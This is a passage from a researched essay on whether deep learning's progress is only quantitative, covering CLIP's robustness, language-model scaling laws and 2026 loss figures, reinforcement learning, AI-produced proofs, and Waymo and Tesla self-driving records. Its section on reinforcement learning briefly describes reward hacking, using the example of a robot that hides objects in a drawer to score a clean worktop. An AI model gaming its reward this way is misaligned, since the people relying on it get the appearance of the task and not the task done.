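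An ordinary network that matches CLIP's 63.4% on ImageNet should score about 50.2% on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 5.8 points higher than that, a margin called effective robustness. The contrast is larger on ObjectNet, where ResNet-152 scored only 29%, although its 78% on ImageNet was far above this CLIP model's score. CLIP was still far less accurate than people.

Larger models of the same type did even better. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) found that the more accurate models were also more robust, and extrapolated that the gap would disappear at about 91% accuracy on ImageNet. But when OpenAI's researchers adapted CLIP to ImageNet's photographs, its accuracy on them rose by 9.2 points while its average robustness fell slightly.

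### Variety or familiarity?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways, which Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They concluded that its gain in robustness came almost entirely from the greater variety of its training pictures. To test the effect of captions, they found the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs and trained a CLIP model on these pairs. It was no more robust than an ordinary network trained on the same photographs. Earlier studies had ruled out the number of pictures as the cause by showing that training on a random part of a collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Captions helped indirectly, by making it possible to use varied pictures that nobody had labelled.

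A network might learn something general about objects from a varied collection, or the collection might contain pictures like those in the test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues looked for such pictures in LAION-400M, a public collection of web pictures and captions. About 3% of the test sketches had a near-duplicate there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. They then deleted every picture that resembled a test sketch more closely than anything in ImageNet did, about 8 million out of 200 million, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 50% to 45%. An ordinary network with the same ImageNet score would have reached about 14%, so close copies explained little of CLIP's advantage.

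Some of the same researchers then found a flaw in this argument. They had deleted sketches of dogs that resembled the test's sketches of dogs, but about 11 million other drawings and paintings remained in the training data. For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), they labelled 19,000 pictures by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from drawings, and used it to extract 57 million photographs. A CLIP model trained only on these photographs scored 18% on drawings and other renditions. A model trained on an equally large random sample of the web pictures scored 40%, although the two did about equally well on photographs. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with drawings, accuracy on drawings rose to 41%. Models trained only on photographs were at a similar disadvantage at every training-set size tested,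 from 4 million pictures to 57 million, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing drawings.

This experiment is the best evidence in the dispute because it changes the training data directly. It suggests that CLIP recognises drawings mainly because it saw similar images in training, but it does not rule out that CLIP also learned something general. The photographs-only model was as robust as ordinary CLIP on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy on drawings. A sceptic might reply that the web photographs probably still included many chairs lying on their sides. Settling this would take another experiment.

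Even if variety is the answer, it may be expensive. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often 4,029 concepts occurred in five training collections and compared the counts with the performance of 34 models. Accuracy on a concept followed roughly

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of training pictures that show the concept, and a and b are fitted constants. Suppose b is 10 points. Going from 1,000 pictures of a bird to 10,000 then adds 10 points, and the next 10 points require 90,000 more pictures. Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the collections. Udandarao and colleagues also built a test of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog and the wormsnake, on which CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet.

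The formula describes differences between concepts, and rare ones may be harder to recognize for reasons other than rarity (a wormsnake looks much like other snakes). But the pattern persisted after the researchers removed the training pictures most similar to the tests, and it also appeared in a model trained on artificial pictures. This counts against trying to cover the long tail by collecting examples of everything in it. The same study also found some support for scaling. Among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was narrowing.

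None of these experiments tested the chatbots of 2026 that accept pictures, which may score far higher on sketches or oddly posed chairs. Higher scores would be useful in practice, but they would not settle the dispute unless the developers disclosed what kinds of picture the models had trained on. A test of generality needs a kind of picture that was missing from the training data, and that is hard to find once a company has collected most of the web.

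### Was Piekniewski right about a bigger AlexNet?

For networks trained only on ImageNet's labelled photographs, the evidence mostly supports Piekniewski's prediction that an AlexNet a thousand times bigger would not be qualitatively better. By 2018 these networks had gained 26 points on ImageNet, but the gap between their ImageNet and ObjectNet scores was as wide as in 2012, and several relied on texture even more than AlexNet did. The gap remained even though engineers had redesigned the networks as well as enlarged them.

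His view that only simulated games could supply enough extra examples was wrong for pictures, as it was for text. CLIP trained on over 300 times as many pictures as AlexNet, all from the web, and it could recognise a category from its name alone, which is a new kind of competence. CLIP also learned from captions by a different method, so it is more than a bigger AlexNet, but it relied on the kind of growth in real-world data that he had thought unavailable.

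He later claimed that a network that has seen only real cats will not recognise even a sketch of one, and this claim has held up better. The photographs-only CLIP model came close to testing it for objects in general. The model scored 18% on drawings, which is far above chance, so "will not recognise" is too strong. But a much smaller number of drawings would have improved its recognition of drawings more than the 57 million photographs did.

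## Language models: steady gains in prediction and new abilities

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), so it needs no labels and can use most of what is on the web. Piekniewski's objections about labels and the supply of examples therefore do not apply, which makes language models the fairest test of whether many small gains in prediction can add up to a new kind of competence.

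Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for scaling in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of research on chess, Go, speech and vision. In each field, researchers had built human knowledge of the subject into their programs, which helped at first but later held them back. Search and learning worked best in the end, because both keep improving as computing power gets cheaper. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complicated to write down, and that researchers should therefore build in only methods that can discover such complexity.

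The essay shows that general methods have tended to beat hand-built knowledge, but not that any particular general method will keep working, and it doesn't address whether predicting text is the right one. Sutton later criticised language models. Two of his four examples are board games, which are highly orderly environments.

### How fast the error falls

The error of a language model, called its loss or log-perplexity, is easy to calculate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability p that it assigned to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text and averaging gives

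L = −average of ln p

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of about 0.92.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss for models that ranged from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. When data and training time were ample, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a fitted constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.076), or 0.84, a cut of about 16%. A second tenfold increase brings the total cut to 30%, and halving the loss takes a model about 9,000 times as large. This is a slow return, as Piekniewski would have expected, but a remarkably steady one, and it gave companies a reason to pay for larger models before anyone knew what those models would be able to do.

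The formula can't hold forever, because it implies that a large enough model would predict every word with certainty. No reader can be certain how a stranger's sentence will end. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, therefore fitted a formula with a floor:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here D is the number of training tokens, and 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of text itself. The fit also implied that companies had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. To test this, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing power.

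The formula gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. If the parameters and the text both grew tenfold, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, the loss would fall to about 1.81. That would halve the reducible part but cut the total by only 6%. The floor of 1.69 is uncertain, because Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) refitted the formula to the same experiments and put it at about 1.82.

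A large improvement on one token can barely change the average loss, so these numbers need not mean that the method is running out of room, as a sceptic might think. In a 500-token passage of worked arithmetic, for example, grammar and habit might settle everything except one digit of the answer. A model that raises its probability for the correct digit from 10% to 90% has learned to do the sum, but its average loss has fallen by only 0.004. A model could therefore gain much of what people would call understanding while its loss falls by the last few hundredths.

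### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects cases in which the loss fell smoothly as models grew, but performance on a task did not improve smoothly. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. For instance, the smaller versions of GPT-3 almost always made mistakes when adding numbers of a few digits, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

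Where a single mistake ruins a task, the compounding of errors can produce such a jump by itself:

| Success per step | Success over 100 steps | Length of task with about even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most reported jumps in ability resulted from how the tests were scored. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, scores rose gradually instead of suddenly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, over 92% of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. They also made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

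They were right about the curves, but that doesn't make the abilities unreal, since an answer with only most of the digits right is no use to someone who needs a sum done. Wei and colleagues had also raised the scoring problem, and pointed out that some of the jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where no long answer has to be correct throughout. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) later found that on some tests, models of different sizes all scored no better than chance until their loss fell below roughly the same value, even under smoother scoring. So the dispute is mostly about whether people can foresee an ability. Both sides can accept that steady gains in prediction sometimes produce an ability that smaller models did not usefully have.

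The software developer Simon Willison wrote in January 2026 that two models from late 2025, GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, had improved incrementally in a way that "tips across an invisible capability line", making much harder coding problems feasible.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) directly tested how gains compound over many steps in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words turn by turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, only the ability to keep going without a mistake. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, a gain that a test with one question per conversation would not have shown, because the smaller models were also perfect on the first turn.

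The table assumes that the steps are independent, but they were not. When Sinha and colleagues put mistakes into the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Scaling let models finish longer tasks, but it did not make them less prone to this problem. Training models to reason at length before answering removed it.

### The loss figures of 2026

Companies seldom publish the loss of their best models, but OpenAI's chief scientist did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results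 in mathematics.

These small differences in loss compound over a passage. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct next token, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%. Over 100 tokens, the model with the lower loss assigns the true passage a probability about three million times higher (e^15).

Progress also sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data on 13 models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under a power law with a floor, each equal cut in loss takes more computing power than the one before, so steady growth in computing power should have slowed progress. The figures are evidence against the view that prediction had stopped improving, and they suggest that something other than size had changed.

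The measurement has weaknesses. OpenAI used its own code as the test text, so newer models may do better simply because they trained on more code. The blogger thezvi (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the test set was small, and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the figures may not correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact. The doubt about using code now looks weaker, because Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested models that anyone can download on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the choice of text made little difference.

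The acceleration may also reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. It could then have solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using the computing power that had become available in the meantime. The progress would still be real, but a few months of it would not justify extending the steep line far into the future.

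Scaling in the strict sense, with the basic method kept the same, probably accounts for well under all of the progress. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better text let a model reach the same test scores with a twelfth of the computing power, and better model designs and training procedures with about a quarter. Most of the gain therefore came from better ways of collecting and filtering text. Their largest runs were tiny by commercial standards, so the proportions may differ for leading models. But *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a disclosure that also suggests scaling was only part of the progress. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations each, far less than outsiders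 had assumed.

### What reinforcement learning added

Thezvi observes that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Yet GPT-5.2 was one of the two models that Willison thought had passed a threshold in coding ability. The gain must have come mainly from what OpenAI did after the model learned to predict text.

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection to Pachocki's measure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Faisal reports Kaplan's examples, in which three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had nearly identical losses of 0.902 to 0.904 but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index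 that combines many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan concludes that a low loss guarantees a certain level of ability without limiting how far further training can raise it. Ivanov gives an extreme example, in which a model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite loss but could be as capable as you like.

Kaplan's other objections concern Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits to loss. Developers could shift the measured loss by changing the training data or the test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. These are reasons not to regulate by loss, but they do little to weaken its value as a record of progress in prediction.

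Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works roughly as follows. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a mathematics problem, and a program gives each a reward r of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes each parameter θ by

Δθ = η × average of (r_i − r̄) × (∂ ln p_i / ∂θ)

where p_i is the probability the model gave to solution i, r̄ is the average reward and η is the step size. If two solutions are right, r̄ is 0.125. Training makes everything in the two right solutions more probable, with a weight of 0.875 each, and everything in the others slightly less probable. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, so it can find methods that appear in no textbook. But if all 16 solutions are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing.

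This is why it is hard to credit the two kinds of training separately. Better prediction takes a model from never solving a problem to occasionally solving it, and only then can reinforcement learning improve it further. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that it largely does not. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt per problem, but when both got many attempts, the original models solved as many problems or more. On this view, reinforcement learning only makes a model reliable at what it could already do by luck.

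"Only" is misleading here, for the reason in the table above. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the original model gets each step right one time in ten. It would need about ten billion attempts to produce the whole proof. If reinforcement learning raises the rate to nine in ten, about a third of attempts succeed. The training adds no new steps, but it makes the proof achievable in practice.

Rough estimates suggest that reinforcement learning contributed substantially to these gains. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index rose by 14 points a year at the frontier after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Ivanov compared 19 downloadable reasoning models and estimated that scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best downloadable models' scores, with a range of 35% to 75%. Both results also include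 gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, which companies began to do as well.

The gains were also uneven. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined. The exception was based on WeirdML, a test that allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on this kind of setting. If that is right, the new training improved performance on the kinds of task it covered and carried over less well to others, the same pattern that CLIP showed with drawings.

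### The proofs of 2026

The strongest evidence against the view that progress has been only quantitative comes from mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with AI, appeared in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. These points determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In the same month, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

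VP ≠ VNP had been an open conjecture since the late 1970s. It concerns two similar quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Written out in full, each has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms for a table with 20 rows and columns. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in roughly n³ operations for n rows. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every logical step.

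These proofs show that deep learning's progress so far has not been only quantitative. Nobody had proved these results before, so no training text contained the proofs. They build on known techniques, as human proofs do. A sceptic could still call this interpolation, in Marcus's sense, but if interpolation includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, it is not a limit worth worrying about.

The proofs' implications for the messy world are much less clear, because a proof checker raises the odds of success. If one attempt in a thousand succeeds, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, and the checker will find it. Checking also stops errors from compounding. If an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time can check each step and try up to three times independently, its success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes a hundred-step task 90% of the time instead of almost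 never. The whole improvement comes from being able to recognise a mistake and undo it without penalty, since the model itself is no better than before.

A robot in a stranger's kitchen can't drop 3,000 bowls to find the right grip, and it has no reliable way to check whether the half-full glass was rubbish. Language model training also lacks reliable checks. Ding and Wang argue that the shortage is more of outside confirmation that text is true than of text itself. They also think that a perfect imitator of human writing would inherit human concepts and would need other evidence to get beyond them. Such evidence is easier to get in mathematics than in a kitchen, where it comes slowly.

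Companies are trying to extend reinforcement learning to work that is harder to score. The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an interview with a researcher who works on this stage of training, describes a move from verifiable rewards to the messier goal of usefulness. This might work, since a rough score is better than none, and a model that has learned to check its own reasoning in mathematics may do so to some extent in other work. But the model can also learn to exploit whatever the score leaves out. For example, if a robot is rewarded when a camera shows a clear worktop, it can get full marks by sweeping everything into a drawer.

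Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss falls from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70, which would take less than a year at the 2026 pace. He may well be right, but he does not say which abilities. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Scaling laws can forecast how well a model will predict the next token, but they have never been able to forecast abilities such as proving a theorem or clearing a table.

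## Self-driving cars

Driving is a hard test of whether a machine can cope with a messy environment. Other people on the road follow their own plans, parked vans hide whatever is behind them, and a mistake can kill someone. Success is easier to measure than in a kitchen, though, because police record serious crashes. In 2018 sceptics rested more of their argument on driving than on any other case, and Piekniewski called driving the biggest blow to deep learning's reputation.

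Part of their evidence came from disengagements, when a human test driver takes over from the software, which California makes companies report. For 2017 Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reported one about every 5,600 miles. The chip maker Nvidia, which had promoted driving with a single network, reported one about every five miles. The measure is crude, because each company chose its own test roads and had some freedom over which takeovers to count. But even Waymo's figure was poor, since an average American drives that far in about five months.

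Companies had also missed their own deadlines. In 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, promised that one of its cars would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 he forecast a million robotaxis on the road by the end of 2020. Tesla carried its first robotaxi passengers in June 2025, with an employee in the front seat.

### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a reconstruction by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at 44 mph and was about 110 metres away, several times its braking distance. The software first classified her as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and classified her as a bicycle 2.6 seconds before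 the impact.

The switching mattered because the software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, and it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. After each switch, it processed Herzberg as a new object. It treated an "other" object as stationary and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would stay in its lane, so it did not predict that she would cross in front of the car. Its designers had not planned for pedestrians away from a crossing. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake for another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent braking for false alarms. The test driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking.

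Piekniewski, working from the NTSB's preliminary findings, was struck that the system spent seconds classifying the object instead of making sure not to hit it. That is a fair criticism of Uber, but only partly of deep learning. The unstable classification was a failure of perception, but engineers wrote the rule that discarded the record of Herzberg's movement, and they chose the one-second delay. If the software had kept that record when the label changed, the car would probably have braked in time.

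### How a Waymo car works

A Waymo car has cameras, radar and lidar, which sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. If an echo returns after t seconds, the object is c × t / 2 away, where c is the speed of light, so an echo after 200 billionths of a second means the object is 30 metres away. Lidar measures distances that a camera-based system has to infer, and it works in the dark. The car needs cameras to detect things like the colour of a traffic light, while radar measures speed well and works well in fog.

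Before a robotaxi service opens, staff drive the streets and build a detailed map of lanes, kerbs, signs and crossings. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that the company would start there with mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. The car finds its own position by matching its sensor readings to the map. The map also supplies the permanent features of the street, which leaves the software to detect what has changed, such as people, vehicles and roadworks.

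Neural networks turn the sensor data into a description of the objects nearby, with their positions and speeds, and predict several possible paths for each one. Planning software then compares trajectories for the car. In simplified form, it picks the trajectory τ with the lowest expected cost:

expected cost(τ) = Σ_k p_k × cost(τ, k)

Here k indexes the possible futures, and p_k is the probability of future k. Suppose a cyclist ahead has a 1% chance of swerving. Overtaking has a cost of 0 if the cyclist rides straight on and 1,000 if the cyclist swerves, so its expected cost is 10. Waiting has a cost of 5 for the lost time, so the car waits. This decision depends on the networks' predictions, and if they gave the swerve a probability of zero, the car would overtake.

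These stages have become less separate. Waymo said in December 2025 that they are now built on one large model, which includes a part adapted from Google's Gemini models for unusual scenes, and that a separate layer checks each planned trajectory. Engineers test new versions in simulation by replaying and altering recorded drives, and a video-generating model now produces some of the simulated scenes.

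Waymo's cars can also contact remote assistance to get more information from a human agent in what the company's safety website calls "certain challenging or uncommon situations". The agents answer questions and can suggest a path, but the software keeps control of the driving.

### Tesla, and how much scaling contributed

Tesla uses little of this structure. Its cars have cameras but no lidar, and they do not depend on a detailed map made in advance. In 2024 Tesla replaced about 300,000 lines of hand-written driving code with a network that turns video into steering, acceleration and braking. The network is trained end-to-end, so an error in the final output, such as a difference from what a good human driver did, leads to adjustments in parameters all the way back to the first layer. Engineers do not have to list object types, so information about a person who fits none of them need not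 be lost between two stages, as it was with Herzberg. Tesla can also collect examples from millions of customers' cars. But engineers have more trouble finding out why such a network made a mistake.

Tesla is therefore closer than Waymo to a pure test of scaling, but its results are still limited. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's cars had driven 380,000 miles without supervision by late July 2026 and over a million by 3 September. In December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but it was unclear whether this included miles with a human supervisor (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*).

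Even 10 million unsupervised miles without a serious-injury crash could easily be luck. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin, Tesla's first robotaxi city, have 0.17 such crashes per million miles, or 1.7 per 10 million. Cars exactly as safe as the average human driver there would have about an 18% chance (e^−1.7) of driving 10 million miles without one.

It is harder to say how much of Waymo's own success is due to deep learning and how much to lidar and detailed maps. Google's cars already had lidar and detailed maps around 2010, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, so these were clearly not enough. Much of what changed in between was learned perception and prediction. The best direct evidence for scaling is a 2025 technical report by Waymo researchers, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*. They trained networks of different sizes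 on 500,000 hours of driving and found that with more computing power, the networks made smaller errors in predicting how road users would move. The error fell as a power law, much as it does when networks predict text. Larger networks also drove better in simulation.

That supports scaling as a way to improve one part of the car. It doesn't show how well the car would drive without the map, the lidar or the remote staff, and Waymo has published no test of this on public roads. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, also combined lidar, maps and deep learning. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian in San Francisco into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a year later. Some of Waymo's success must therefore come from how carefully it tests and operates its cars.

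### Waymo's crash record

Waymo counts crashes in its rider-only miles, those driven with no human driver, and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%. Waymo (2026) reported a larger reduction over more than 170 million miles. Alvarez (2026) described a further update, from June, in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*.

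| Driving up to | Rider-only miles | Reduction in crashes with serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56.7 million | 85% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% |
| March 2026 | over 220 million | 94% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% |

The latest figure comes from very few crashes. Waymo's rates imply that its cars had three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix, while human drivers would have had about 58. With a count of three, the true long-run average could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure, so chance can't explain the difference.

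The human benchmark uses police-reported crashes and estimated miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding freeways. Since crash rates vary within a county, Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. People also fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. If it does this by dividing the reported rate by 0.68, then without the correction the reduction in crashes with any injury would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparison of serious injuries isn't corrected this way, which if anything favours the human drivers.

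Some other differences are harder to adjust for. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, and Waymo can suspend its service in a storm while other people still have to drive. The human average also includes old cars and drunk drivers. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly accounts for old cars by comparing Waymo's cars with drivers of recent models. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles. Waymo says it cannot yet calculate a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

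A self-driving car never drinks, tires or looks at a phone, so it could have far fewer crashes than people while understanding traffic less well than they do. The breakdown by crash type fits this possibility. There were 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 2 involving a single vehicle, compared with an expected 72. Steady attention prevents many crashes of both kinds. Front-to-rear crashes fell less, from an expected 169 to 88, perhaps because even a perfect driver can't stop someone else from running into the back of the car.

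Even so, the record of self-driving cars shows that the strongest sceptical forecast of 2018, that they would not be fit for the road, was wrong. They had only seven injury crashes with pedestrians in 271 million miles, where human drivers would have had 93, and a system that often misjudged other road users would not have had so few.

### How many miles would show that the cars kill fewer people?

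Deaths are so rare that even this much driving says little about them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND worked out how far a fleet would have to go. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so λ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. If a fleet had exactly that rate, the chance of no deaths in m miles would be e^(−λm). To be 95% confident that the fleet's rate is no worse than the human one, this chance must be 5% or less:

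e^(−λm) ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 3.0 / λ ≈ 275 million miles

One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate.

Waymo had driven just under 275 million miles by June 2026 and was adding over 4 million a week, so it has since passed 275 million. But people have died in crashes involving its cars. In San Francisco in January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so by its own method the zero-death calculation does not apply. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, which makes it a poor match for city streets. Waymo does not report deaths separately and says it has not driven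 enough miles for a statistically significant result.

The calculation also assumes that the same software drove every mile, but Waymo keeps changing its software. A new version could be much better than the old one or have a new fault, and either would take a long time to show up in the pooled record.

### Closed lanes, dark signals and stopped buses

The crash figures leave out mistakes that injure no one. Most of Waymo's known failures in 2025 and 2026 caused no injuries and occurred in situations that are individually rare. Several led to recalls, which in this industry usually means updating the cars' software or restricting their operation while they stay in service.

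School buses are a well-documented example. American drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars could pass such buses after slowing or stopping. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, is now examining whether the update was adequate.

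A similar failure involved police officers directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a car followed an officer's directions, something then blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November 2026. In both failures, the car responded correctly at first but wrongly later. A human driver knows that an order to stop still holds when a lorry hides the officer. The Uber software similarly lost track of Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her. Waymo has not published the technical causes, so the fault could lie in a hand-written rule or in what the networks learned.

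The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 showed that Waymo's cars depended on remote staff. A fire at a substation left about 130,000 customers without electricity and many traffic lights dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars sometimes sent a remote agent a request for confirmation first, and there were so many requests at once that some cars stood waiting in the road. Waymo suspended the service, then gave the cars information about power cuts so that they would proceed more decisively. A person who has passed three dark signals in a row concludes that the power is out, but Waymo had to supply its cars with that information.

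In May 2026 Waymo issued a recall over flooded roads. A few centimetres of water can look much like a metre, so a driver has to judge the depth from clues such as the kerbs and other cars. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, compares the remedy to the later one for freeways, which was simply to stop the cars from driving on them.

Waymo's cars had the most trouble with freeway construction zones. In April and May 2026, cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones. Waymo restricted their freeway driving for a time, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 of them, as CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reported. Another 11 incidents in closed lanes followed between 1 October and 9 November. On 11 November California barred Waymo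 from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. A new recall covered all 4,488 of its cars. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a fix.

These incidents were rare, at about one per two million miles of all driving. The fleet drove 4 million miles a week, or over 20 million miles in that period. No one was hurt, but workers in a closed lane rely on drivers to stay out of it, and the failures continued after Waymo had known about them for months.

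California also cited a case in which a Waymo car tried to pass a police traffic break, where patrol cars weave across all the lanes to slow everyone behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls meeting one for the first time after moving to California. Hogan was confused but slowed down and stayed behind, because an officer swerving with the lights on probably doesn't want to be passed. A driver can infer this from some idea of what police officers want, without a rule in the driving manual. Hogan argues that driving is largely social behaviour, and expects companies to solve such cases one at a time, as human drivers do.

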